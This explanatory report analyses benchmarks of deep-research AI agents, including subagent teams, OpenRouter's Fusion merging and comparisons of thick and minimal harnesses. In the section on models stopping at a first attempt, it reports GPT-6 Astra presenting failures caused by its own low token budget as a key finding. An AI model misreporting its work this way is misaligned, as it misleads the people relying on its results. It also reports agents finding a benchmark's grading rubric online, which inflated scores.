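In July 2026, OpenAI made a similar design available as a setting called ultra, which runs four agents in parallel by default. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), ultra raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on BrowseComp by 1.8 points. It also raised scores on two tests that don't involve research. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, the score rose from 88.8 to 91.9, with 28% fewer errors. On SEC-Bench Pro, a security test, it rose from 71.2 to 74.3, with 11% fewer errors.

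OpenAI also reports higher token use and shorter times, so this is another comparison between a cheaper run and a more expensive one. The times and costs are estimates from a simulation.

A newer model working alone can score about as high as several agents running an older one. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5 on BrowseComp as a single agent, 0.7 points below four agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 alone beat Opus 4.8 with subagents by two points. But Opus 4.8 alone scored 2.3 points below Opus 4.6 with subagents, so waiting for the next model isn't always a good substitute for adding subagents.

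Developers no longer have to build any of this. In OpenAI's interface, one setting lets the model create subagents. OpenAI's servers give it six actions: it can start a subagent, message it, assign it more work, wait for it, interrupt it or list all the agents. By default, up to three subagents can run at once, and they can create subagents of their own. They all use the same model and tools, so a developer can't use this setting to combine an expensive orchestrator with cheaper subagents. The setting was still in beta in November 2026, but it worked with OpenAI's best models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. A "plain" model may now have subagents switched on, just as it may have filtering or compaction.

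### Comparisons at equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to hold the budget constant in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the best of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and prompts. A single agent could take more steps than each team member, to make up for working alone.

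The table shows average scores for the single agent and two of the teams. In one, an orchestrator directs subagents. In the other, peers work on the problem separately and then debate until they agree.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | One agent | Orchestrator and subagents | Peers who debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 60.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | search for one answer | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
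| Workbench | office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software | 52.2 | 50.6 | 49.4 |
| PlanCraft | crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

Subagents nearly doubled the score in finance, halved it in PlanCraft, and made almost no difference on BrowseComp-Plus. Kim and colleagues report an average change of −0.3% across all teams and benchmarks, but the results vary so widely that this average mostly reflects which benchmarks they chose.

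They also tested teams whose members worked separately and whose answers the harness joined together without comparing them. On BrowseComp-Plus, these teams scored 35% below the single agent. Parallel searching alone was therefore harmful, and the findings have to be checked against each other.

### How equal the budgets were

The study's budgets were less equal than they look. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps and the average number of reasoning tokens, but apparently didn't enforce a token limit on each run. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while an orchestrator and its subagents took a combined 27.7. Some of the large gain in finance may therefore come from taking nearly four times as many turns. The teams had that advantage on BrowseComp-Plus too, which makes their tiny gain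 there even less impressive.

It isn't obvious how to define an equal budget for a single agent and a team. In a pilot for the same critique, a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Every member of a team reads the instructions, so matching total tokens would mostly penalise the team for reading the same prompt several times. Matching only the tokens the agents write would ignore the real expense of reading. The critique uses a stricter version of the second approach, in which messages between agents count toward the same limit as their other output.

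The runs in Kim and colleagues' study were also small, averaging about 4,800 reasoning tokens, while Anthropic's agents could use a million tokens each. Seven turns are unlikely to fill a modern context window. Separate contexts are one of the main reasons for using subagents, but they can't help much if one context has plenty of room.

This may explain why the two companies' results conflict with one of the study's main conclusions. Kim and colleagues used a statistical model of all 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark to estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%. Yet Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both gained from extra agents when they already scored above 90%.

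The 45% figure is also imprecise. Leaving aside the other terms, the estimated effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect reaches zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. But the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Changing only that number within its interval moves the threshold from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The estimate gives decent evidence that extra agents help less when one agent already does well, but little evidence for any particular cut-off.

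*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) treats the choice more generally, as whether to use a fixed budget to make one agent stronger or to run more agents. A key quantity in its theory is how quickly a single agent improves as its share of the budget grows. If the agent is still improving quickly, splitting the budget takes away tokens it would have used well. If its improvement has slowed, the same tokens may do more good in a fresh context. Kim and colleagues' agents, which had few turns, were probably closer to the first situation, and Opus 5 with 10 million tokens to the second.

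A decisive test would compare one current model with a team of its copies, giving both the same budget per question and repeating the comparison at several budgets. The tasks would need to end in a report, unlike BrowseComp's. The closest result is LongCat's ablation, in which reports scored slightly lower when one researcher handled every section.

### Questions that divide well and questions that don't

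Kim and colleagues read the agents' runs to see why the results differed so much between finance and PlanCraft. In a finance task about a merger, the single agent searched the news, then the company's filings, and examined neither in depth. The orchestrator gave the news, the filings and the effect on operations to different subagents and combined what they found. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item. The multi-agent team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the recipe took one instant lookup and every agent could already see the inventory.

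The contrast comes from whether one part of the task depends on the result of another. Difficulty doesn't explain it, since Kim and colleagues gave the two benchmarks almost the same complexity score. OpenAI similarly advises developers to use subagents for comparing several documents or investigating different possible causes of a failure, and a single agent when each step depends on the one before or when the whole task is short.

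On DRACO, Perplexity's product also had its largest lead over plain Claude in finance. If the product splits its searches in a similar way, that could explain part of the lead, but so could better access to company filings.

Many research questions divide well only after some initial work. In the battery-bus example, the orchestrator first has to find the towns and decide whether "saving money" includes the cost of the chargers. If it leaves that decision to the subagents, one may count the chargers and another may not, and the figures in the final table won't be comparable. The orchestrator could research one town itself, learn that grants and chargers matter, and then assign the other towns.

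In 2025, Anthropic considered coding a poor fit for multiple agents, because most coding tasks have fewer parts that agents can work on in parallel than research does. A year later, Anthropic tested Opus 5 on ProgramBench, where agents have to rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. A team of five agents took less than half as long as one agent to pass 60% of the hidden tests, and an orchestrator with subagents got the highest final score. Each member of the team worked on its own copy of the code and shared its changes with the others. How well a task can be divided therefore depends partly on the tools for combining the agents' work.

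## OpenRouter Fusion: several answers merged into one

In OpenRouter's Fusion, several models each research the whole question, rather than a part of it as subagents do, and another model merges their answers into one. OpenRouter launched Fusion in June 2026, and Thomas's *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* reported its scores on DRACO. Fusion scored 65.5 with two copies of Claude Opus 4.8, while Opus 4.8 alone scored 58.8. The base model was the same throughout, so the 6.7-point gain came from the harness.

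### How Fusion merges the answers

A developer sends Fusion one request, as if calling a single model. Fusion passes the request to a panel of models, which work at the same time and don't see each other's answers. In the DRACO test, every model had web search, page fetching and a shell for running commands, whether it ran alone or in a panel.

Another model then reads all the answers and lists where they agree, where they contradict each other, what only some of them cover, and what they all miss. The last model uses that list to write the final answer. OpenRouter calls the model that makes the list a judge, but it doesn't grade anything. A separate judge model produced the DRACO scores by grading each report three times.

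For the battery-bus question, one panel member might find the council audit and subtract the cost of the chargers, while another finds only the mayor's claim that fuel bills halved. The list would include this contradiction, and the writer could rely on the audit. If neither member had checked who paid for the buses, the list might also include funding as a gap. But the next step is writing, so the gap would probably stay unfilled.

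A harness could instead pick the best answer and discard the rest. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared the two methods and found that merging did much better on deep research, because the good material was spread across several runs. The difference was smaller for short-answer searches, where a run is usually clearly right or wrong. This is also why OpenAI could take the consensus of 64 tries on GAIA, a method that doesn't work for long reports.

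### A second attempt or a second model

In the table, Opus 4.8 wrote the final answer for every panel.

| Panel | Merged score | Best member alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 twice | 65.5 | 58.8 | 6.7 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 67.6 | 60.0 | 7.6 |
| Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | 60.0 | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | 69.0 | 65.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7 | 60.3 | 4.4 |

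The first two rows suggest that using different models contributed the smaller part of the gain, although Thomas presents the results as evidence for "the benefits of model diversity". Pairing Opus 4.8 with a second copy of itself scored 6.7 points above Opus 4.8 alone, and replacing that copy with GPT-5.5 added another 2.1, for a total gain of 8.8. Some of the 2.1 points may reflect a slightly better panel member, since GPT-5.5 alone scored 1.2 points above Opus 4.8 alone. A 2.1-point difference on 100 tasks could also be chance.

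Thomas acknowledges this, and concludes that much of the gain comes from the synthesis step. The experiment doesn't quite show that either, because the pair of Opuses also made two attempts instead of one and could presumably make twice as many tool calls. To isolate the effect of comparing and rewriting, OpenRouter could give a single Opus report to the comparing model and the writer. The score might well rise, since in the FS-Researcher ablations, changing only how the model wrote the report from the same notes made a difference of several points on another benchmark.

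The extra tool calls could matter just as much. OpenRouter capped the number of calls, and Thomas suspects that Opus 4.8 would have done better with a higher cap, partly because DeepSeek V4 Pro beat it with a score of 60.3. Anthropic's score of 80.4 for the same model, though from a different judge, also suggests that a single Opus 4.8 scored below its best here. Nobody has published the obvious test, which would give one Opus 4.8 the pair's total budget.

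### How much two attempts could gain

By a simple estimate, the merging achieved about 28% of the gain that a perfect merger would have. Suppose that Opus 4.8 has a 58.8% chance of meeting any given criterion in the rubric, and that two attempts are independent. Both then miss it 17.0% of the time (0.412 × 0.412), so at least one meets it 83.0% of the time. A perfect merger would keep everything that either attempt got right and score 83.0, a gain of 24.2 points. The observed gain was 6.7 points.

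Two things could account for the missing 72%. The attempts may share their errors, because two copies of the same model write similar queries to the same search engine, find the same pages and overlook the same filing. The synthesis may also lose material if the writer drops a fact that only one report contained.

The calculation simplifies a lot. A DRACO score is a weighted average with penalties for faults, so 58.8 isn't really a probability, and a fault in one report can end up in the merged one. Criteria also differ in difficulty. If Opus met half of them 90% of the time and the other half 27.6% of the time, its average would still be 58.8%, but two independent attempts would together meet only 73.3% of the criteria on average. The observed gain would then be 46% of the possible gain. If Opus nearly always met some criteria and almost never met others, the synthesis could even be close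 to perfect. The 28% is therefore better read as a low estimate of how well the synthesis works.

For Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 83.5%, and the merged report achieved about 34% of the possible gain over the two models' average score. Different models may therefore miss slightly fewer of the same things, which would fit the small benefit from diversity.

*Argus* (2026) supports the shared-errors explanation. According to the paper, gains from parallel runs in earlier systems level off after a few runs because the runs keep finding the same evidence. The Argus harness instead has each searcher look for a different missing piece of evidence. With one searcher, it scored 5.5 points higher than the same model searching without the harness, and with eight, 12.7 points higher. Fusion already lists gaps, so a second round of searching to fill them would be natural to try.

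### Cheaper models and the cost of a panel

The three cheaper models scored 64.7 together, 0.6 points below Fable 5, at half its cost. Opus 4.8, a more expensive model, wrote their final answer. A panel of three expensive models costs roughly twice as much as Fable 5. Thomas also says that requests often take two to three times as long through Fusion.

*Surpassing Frontier Performance with Model Fusion* (Thomas, 2026) reported an earlier round of results two weeks before the launch. In that round, the models had no shell, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the cheap panel's final answer.

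| | May | June |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 42.0 | 43.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 alone | 27.3 | 53.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro alone | 40.6 | 60.3 |
| All three merged | 63.8 | 64.7 |

Kimi and DeepSeek improved by 26 and 20 points, but the panel hardly changed. Its lead over its best member fell from 21.8 points in May to 4.4 in June, so the May results alone would have made Fusion's gain look five times as large. The June results suggest that leaving out code execution affected the comparison between single models and panels, whereas Thomas had argued in May that it would only shift all the scores. Something held the two models back when they worked alone in May, and merging made up for most of it. Perhaps they found good material but often failed to turn it into a complete report.

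The May results also suggest that adding models to a panel does not necessarily improve its score. Adding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 43.5 alone, to the panel of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 changed the score from 66.0 to 65.9. The larger panel scored 2.4 points higher on academic tasks and 2.7 lower on general knowledge, but each domain had too few tasks for either difference to mean much. In June, adding the same model to a similar pair raised the score by 0.7 points.

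### How far to trust the scores

OpenRouter sells Fusion and ran the test itself. It kept the tools identical, which most comparisons of this kind don't do, but it didn't match total spending. The cost of a panel includes several full attempts and two more steps, so the scores show what a developer gets by spending more, not how best to spend a fixed amount.

Another problem is that the Fable 5 results leave out the seven tasks its content filters blocked. Its score of 65.3 would have been 60.7 if it had scored zero on all seven, and 67.7 if it had scored 100 on each. Its panel with GPT-5.5 would likewise have scored between 64.2 and 71.2. The panel of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.3 on all 100 tasks, so it isn't clear which panel was better.

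### Replications

*Surpassing Fable Frontier Performance with Fusion*, a post from TrustedRouter, describes an attempt to reproduce OpenRouter's result on DRACO. A panel that included GPT-5.5, Opus, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, with Opus 4.8 as the writer, scored 70.6, which is 1.6 points above OpenRouter's best. This is good evidence that someone outside OpenRouter can reach a similar score. But the lead is small and the judge model graded each report only once, so the result is poor evidence that the larger panel beats OpenRouter's best.

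*Agentic Routing* (2026) found a much smaller gain in quality. Its panel scored 60.82 on DRACO, only 1.02 points above Fable 5 alone, but cost 68.9% less, at $0.38 per task. The researchers chose the panel and the writer to do well on this benchmark, which could easily account for a one-point lead. The saving is too large to explain that way, and it may be the more useful result for developers.

LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests between models, tested merging on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. In *Model Fusion*, Fable 5 solved 9 of 21 tasks alone and 14 when it merged its own work with that of Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Merging raised spending by 36% and lengthened the typical step from 6 seconds to 30. With merging, Fable 5 solved six tasks that it had failed alone and failed one that it had solved. If the two set-ups were equally good, a split at least that uneven would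 turn up about one time in eight, so this is only a hint that merging helps outside research. LiteLLM's harness also merged answers at nearly every step, whereas OpenRouter merges finished reports.

The team behind vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, built its own version within days of OpenRouter's launch. vLLM's *Beyond One Model* repeats OpenRouter's scores, stresses that they are OpenRouter's own, and calls for a larger public evaluation. Unlike OpenRouter's version, vLLM's gives the panel members no tools, which probably matters for research. Only the final model can request a search, so the panel members all comment on the same results and none can find a source that another missed.

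### Models that stop at the first attempt

A model with tools could do some of this without a panel by finishing a draft, starting again from different queries and comparing the two drafts, but current models apparently seldom do. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met this standard, and that they relied on their first attempts in research tasks.

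An example from the month before shows the harm that can result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A second attempt with a higher budget would have contradicted the first, and a model comparing the two could have flagged the contradiction. But a second copy of GPT-6 Astra might have chosen the same budget.

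Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This could weaken Fusion, because Opus 4.8 wrote both a draft and the final answer in three panels. If it favours its own draft, it will leave out good material from the others. A run in which the final answer comes from a model that wrote none of the drafts would show whether this happens.

### Benchmark answers on the open web

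While testing Fusion, OpenRouter discovered that the panel models were finding DRACO's grading rubric online without looking for it. A DRACO task is long and specific, so a page that reproduces the task will match a search on its wording better than almost any ordinary page. The rubric lists the facts that the judge model will check, so a model that has read it can cover them all without doing the research. OpenRouter blocked the sites that hosted the rubric in both the search and the fetching tool, and produced all its published scores after that. Thomas doesn't say whether the shell could reach the internet.

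More searching raises the risk. If a single attempt had a 5% chance of finding the rubric, three independent attempts would have a 14% chance of finding it at least once. Merging can then carry the leak into the final answer, because the member that read the rubric has correct facts that no other member found, and the comparing model is supposed to pick out such unique findings for the writer. A leak therefore tends to help a thick harness more than a thin one, and its effect can be mistaken for a benefit of the harness.

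Short-answer benchmarks have the same problem, as Anthropic's corrections to its BrowseComp scores show. Block lists help only with copies that someone has noticed, and new copies keep appearing, partly because careful researchers publish their work. TrustedRouter put every prompt, tool call and graded answer from its DRACO test online. This lets others check the score, but later models may also find the material when they search the web.

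## Cases where the plain model or the simpler harness did better

Report planning, subagents and merging all raised scores, but a more complex harness can also lower them. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) found that in spring 2025, ChatGPT with ordinary web search answered research questions better than OpenAI's Deep Research. The researchers ran the comparison at FutureSearch, a startup that sells AI research. Their benchmark is unrelated to the similarly named DeepResearch Bench.

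Bosse and colleagues' 89 tasks have checkable answers. One task is to find how many Class II medical device recalls the US Food and Drug Administration has recorded. Another is to estimate how likely it is that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. FutureSearch stored thousands of web pages for each task so its own agents could search the same pages every time. Commercial products can't search the stored pages, so Bosse and colleagues ran each product once on the live web. They used only 66 of the tasks for this, because the others required blocking a page that revealed the answer.

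| Company | Chat with web search | Research product | Which scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT with o3 | Deep Research | Chat, clearly |
| Perplexity | Perplexity Pro | Deep Research | Chat, clearly |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini Deep Research | Product, clearly |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Research | Product, within the margin of noise |

In a guide for users, FutureSearch (2025) reports that regular chat "often outperformed" the dedicated tools. Regular chat won two comparisons, lost one and nearly tied another, which is weak evidence for a general rule, especially with one run per task. ChatGPT with o3 had the most convincing win, because it also beat every other product and agent in the test.

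Claude 3.7 Sonnet did noticeably worse in Anthropic's products than in FutureSearch's agent, a simple loop with a search tool and a page reader. OpenAI's o3 did noticeably better in ChatGPT than in the simple loop. On the live web, the loop scored 0.51 out of 1 with o3 and 0.49 with Claude. Bosse and colleagues estimate that a perfect agent would get about 0.8, because some of the grading is subjective.

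### Reasons for the low scores

The ability to read PDFs explains Claude's case. Several tasks depended on PDFs, which FutureSearch's agent could read but neither of Anthropic's products could at the time.

The reason for OpenAI's result is less certain. ChatGPT with o3 tended to check its findings before answering, which FutureSearch thinks may explain its lead. OpenAI had also trained its research product to write long reports, which are little help when the task is to find one number. The product's version of o3 dated from February 2025, two months before the o3 in ChatGPT, so ChatGPT may have had the better model.

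The test's method probably lowered the research products' scores somewhat. After each answer, the testers asked for it again in a fixed format. One product found 19 links but listed only 17 of them in the formatted version. Gemini Deep Research couldn't produce the format, so the testers exported its report and had Gemini 2.5 Pro convert it. They corrected the errors they noticed, but a product that writes long reports can lose more information when its answer is reformatted.

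Bosse and colleagues also looked for repeated searches and forgotten findings, though only in their own agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in thinking mode, repeated an earlier tool call in 24% of its steps and overlooked something it had already found in 11%. GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, repeated calls in 29% of its steps and overlooked earlier findings in 36%. Forgetting was associated with lower scores, but repetition had no clear relationship with them. Together with invented details, these faults explained only about a tenth of the variation in scores, so most failures had other causes.

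The benchmark now has 169 tasks. FutureSearch last updated its leaderboard in June 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort in first place on 0.553. The leaderboard no longer lists commercial products, so we can't tell from it whether chat still beats any of them. Going from low to high effort raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.514 to 0.553 but lowered GPT-5's from 0.496 to 0.481. The newer Opus 4.8 scored only 0.502 at high effort, perhaps because FutureSearch's simple agent doesn't suit it. In Anthropic's own harness, it beat Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp.

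Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard offers a cleaner comparison because it lists the same model in two harnesses. Its *DeepSeek R1* page gives GAIA scores of 30.30% with a general-purpose agent and 24.85% with Open Deep Research, Hugging Face's free imitation of OpenAI's product. The research harness also cost about twice as much. The accuracy gap is nine questions out of 165, so it could be due to chance. But the leaderboard's *HF Open Deep Research* page lists runs with 15 models, and none of them offered the best accuracy for its price.

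### Opus 4.7 in a minimal harness

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act As a Real Researcher* that a strong model might do better with less software around it, because a rigid procedure gets in its way. They base this on 82 tasks like those a research intern might face. In one, a supervisor tells the agent to change an experimental result to fit the hypothesis. In another, the agent has to recognise that an approach is a dead end after five failed experiments. The agents work mostly on files, so the tasks don't test web research.

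Three models ran in all three harnesses. Mini-SWE-Agent is a minimal loop, while Hermes Agent and Claude Code have many more built-in tools and functions. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | Mini-SWE-Agent | Hermes Agent | Claude Code | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.8 | 61.4 | 56.3 | 5.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.8 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 2.0 |

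Replacing MiniMax with Opus raised the score by 11.5 points in the minimal harness but by only 6.1 in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues conclude that "over-engineered" harnesses can limit highly intelligent models.

These results are too few to show that the minimal harness is better than Claude Code with Opus. Each agent tried each task once, so the 6.1-point gap is five tasks, and the margin of error on each of Opus's scores is about 10 points either way. A task-by-task comparison is also inconclusive. Claude Code with Opus was the only combination of harness and model to notice that every result in a fabricated dataset ended in the same digits, so the minimal harness must have failed at least one task that Claude Code solved. To finish five ahead, it must have solved at least six that Claude Code failed. Even a six-to-one split would occur about 12% of the time if the two harnesses were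 equally good.

The spread for the weaker models doesn't fit the argument well either. Qwen's scores varied almost as much as Opus's, and its best harness was Hermes. MiniMax's 58.1 can't be a percentage of 82 whole tasks, so a few runs are probably missing from it.

Each task consists of several smaller checks, and the share of checks passed is a less noisy measure. Opus passed 89.7% in the minimal harness and 87.9% in Claude Code, a gap of only 1.8 points. MiniMax's gap was 1.4 points. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues call harness differences "real but second-order". They also never removed anything from Claude Code, so even a clear gap wouldn't show that rigidity caused it.

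*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), a larger test, found nearly the opposite. It ran five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each of 139 questions. The first harness was a simple loop, the second had the model write a plan and then carry it out from a fresh prompt, and the third and most elaborate had a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed the work. On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the simple loop and 84% in the most elaborate harness. These figures leave out runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as wrong cuts the gain from 28 to 14 points.

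On the easier questions, the extra structure helped Opus little or not at all, and having to plan first hurt Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the test. Haiku scored 22.6%, about 23 points below its score with its best harness.

Some of Opus's gain may come from tools, because the simple loop had a web browser while the other two harnesses had a search tool. This difference matters less for Haiku's drop, because Haiku also did clearly worse with the plan-first harness than with the planner, actor and rater, and those two harnesses had the same tools.

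Evidence from coding agents is inconclusive. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), a full-featured harness's lead over Mini-SWE-Agent shrank from about 6 points to 2.67 as the Qwen model improved. This suggests that a strong model needs the extra software less, but not that the software harms it. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) calls the link between model strength and harness effects "contested", and cites a survey in which the ranking of models reversed between harnesses.

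### Coding agents on business research

In September 2026, three coding agents wrote better business reports than Exa Agent, which was built for research. *AI Deep Research* (Kalelioğlu, 2026) compared five tools on 20 briefs about choosing vendors, planning migrations, modelling costs and researching regulations. Exa Agent, from one of the search companies in OpenRouter's test, was the only one of the five built specifically for research. Each brief had 42 to 74 pass-or-fail requirements, and a separate checklist covered 434 facts across all 20.

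| Tool | Requirements score | Facts included | Cost per report | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 0.790 | 46.8% | $13.38 | 42 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 0.775 | 48.0% | $17.56 | 36 |
| Grok CLI (xAI) | 0.699 | 38.0% | $1.91 | 13 |
| Exa Agent | 0.584 | 22.5% | $1.00 | 5.5 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 0.565 | 25.0% | $0.58 | 7 |

Exa scored below the top three tools, and the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, even though each tool wrote only one report on each of 20 briefs. All three gaps remain statistically significant in Kalelioğlu's paired tests after correction for the number of comparisons.

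The cause of the deficit is unclear because the tools ran on different models, and the two leaders spent at least 13 times as much as Exa and took more than six times as long. Gemini CLI is also a coding agent and did no better than Exa, so being a coding agent isn't enough. The fairest comparison is between Exa and Grok CLI, which scored 0.115 higher but cost about twice as much and took about twice as long. A harness that stops after five minutes to save money may produce a worse report even if it is well designed for research. Giving Exa Agent a budget of $13 per report would test this, if it could use that much.

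The judges are also a concern because they come from the makers of the three top-scoring tools. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 graded the reports, and Claude Opus 5 settled their disagreements. Google and Exa had no model on the panel. Judge models can favour their own style, but that would be a weaker explanation for why Claude Code included more than twice as many of the required facts as Exa. AIMultiple, which published the test, sells automation services. It keeps the briefs private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

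### Splitting a task in the wrong place

The clearest evidence that a harness can damage a strong model's work comes from tests on long documents. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on collections of text that fit in a single call, both without a harness and through four different ones. RLM cuts the text into pieces and sends them to further model calls. OpenCode and Mini-SWE-Agent let the model search files and run commands. The fourth is a loop with a search tool that finds passages by meaning. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

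| Task | Reading directly | Mini-SWE-Agent | RLM | OpenCode | Search loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find people who meet several conditions | 58 | 42 | 44 | 56 | 32 |
| Find memos that contradict the rest | 44 | 100 | 92 | 10 | 6 |
| Trace a calculation through past records | 94 | 88 | 76 | 96 | 82 |
| Find programs that do the same thing | 44 | 42 | 2 | 0 | 52 |

The program task shows how dividing the work badly hurts results. The model has to find five matching pairs among 200 programs, many of which are near-copies with one small change. RLM used its extra calls to sort the programs by purpose, which put each program in a group with all its near-copies. The main model still had too many candidates to tell apart. RLM got 2% right and cost ten times as much as reading everything directly.

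If thick harnesses do worse because they divide the work badly, they should do worst when the answer depends on comparing parts with each other and the material would have fit in one context. For example, finding out which of ten news stories copied a wrong figure from another requires comparing the stories, because no single story reveals the copying. In Kim and colleagues' study, teams of agents scored far below a single agent on PlanCraft, which fits this pattern.

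Weaker models gained more from a harness. Qwen3.8-27B got nothing right by reading directly and averaged 38.5% in its best harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose only from 60% to 68%. A harness that helps a model that struggles with long texts can hinder one that reads them well.

### Losing information between steps

The memo task shows a related fault. Suppose one memo has Ms. Lee teaching Algebra 101, another schedules her for Monday at 9 a.m., and a third schedules the Algebra teacher for Friday at 2 p.m. The contradiction appears only when all three are read together. OpenCode often used separate calls to check overlapping batches of memos, so a call could miss the contradiction if its batch included only two of the three. OpenCode found the full set of contradictions only 10% of the time.

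Mini-SWE-Agent got every answer right on this task, at half the cost of direct reading. The model copied the facts into one table and wrote a short program that checked each claim against the others. The extra steps helped because they kept all the facts together.

Hand-offs should therefore do the most harm when a detail becomes important only after another part of the search has finished. Each further summary adds a chance of losing that detail. A harness that keeps the original pages available, as FS-Researcher does with its saved files, should lose fewer details. This also suggests that errors will often be omissions, like the missing grant in the battery-bus example.

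### Using a long procedure for a short question

Many questions need only one good search and a check. A harness that always writes a plan, searches every branch and fills in a report has more chances to bury or replace a correct answer. If this effect is large, the plain model should do better on narrow lookups and worse on broad reports. On *DRACO*, plain Opus 4.6 outscored Perplexity's product on the needle-in-a-haystack tasks, but there were only six such tasks.

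The better evidence suggests that a fixed procedure usually wastes effort on easy questions without making a strong model much less accurate. In Starace's test, Opus's scores on the easier questions differed by at most 3 points across the three harnesses, after he excluded the spoiled runs. Haiku's collapse is the exception, possibly because a weak model writes a poor plan and then follows it, though Starace didn't examine whether this happened.

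### An old model inside the product

A product can also lose because its maker hasn't updated the model. On *Super Research* (2026), a benchmark of very complex questions, Moonshot's Kimi K2 with built-in search scored 26.16, while OpenAI's research agents on o3 and o4-mini scored about 22. Gemini Deep Research led with 28.62, so deep research products didn't do badly overall. OpenAI's two agents ran on models from early 2025, and a newer model with a simple harness could beat them even if their harness helped.

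If a research agent does worse than a plain model because it runs on an older model, it should score lower on most kinds of task. The gap should widen with each new model release, then close when the maker updates the agent's model, even if the harness stays the same. If the harness divides the work badly or loses details, the problem would persist after the update and would mainly affect questions whose parts depend on each other.

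## Models trained to do the research loop themselves

The maker of a research product can change the model as well as the software around it. OpenAI and Google both trained their agents' models on search tasks so that the models would make many of the decisions a harness otherwise makes, such as when to search again.

These models were trained with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. On the battery-bus question, an attempt that opens the council audit would score higher than one that repeats the mayor's claim. After thousands of tasks like this, the model would look for primary documents more often, even though nobody had instructed it to.

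OpenAI trained its February 2025 agent on hard tasks that needed a web browser and Python. According to its launch post, the model learned to plan a search over many steps and to backtrack when necessary. Google's December 2025 agent ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and Haas and Basu Mallick credit its accuracy partly to multi-step reinforcement learning for search.

### OpenAI's launch comparison

At the launch, OpenAI compared its agent with o1, an earlier model, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of about 3,000 expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects. The agent got 26.6% right, and o1, which had no tools, got 9.1%.

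The agent ran on a specially trained version of o3, a newer model than o1, and had tools and a harness that let it work for up to half an hour. The 17.5-point gap shows that this combination was much better than o1 alone, but it doesn't show which part mattered.

OpenAI's later figures suggest that the newer model mattered most. o3 itself, released in April 2025, scored about 20% on the same test without tools and about 25% with browsing and Python. On that comparison, the newer model without tools accounts for roughly 11 of the 17.5 points, tools for about 5, and the rest of the research product for less than 2. This split is approximate because the April o3 was a later version that OpenAI had also trained to use tools.

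### The same model before and after training

The effect of training is easier to see in work from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its models, code and training data. Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B* gives average scores on seven benchmarks for one small model at three stages:

| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, in Ai2's search pipeline | 38.6 |
| After fine-tuning on example research runs | 56.0 |
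| After reinforcement learning as well | 63.7 |

Because the untrained model already had Ai2's search pipeline, training explains most or all of the 25.1-point gain. About two-thirds of the gain came from imitating examples, before reinforcement learning began.

The trained model in *DR Tulu* (2025) chooses its search tool according to the task, instead of following rules a developer wrote into the harness. It can run a Google search that returns snippets, search scientific papers for relevant paragraphs, or open a page.

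### Building a search engine to practise on

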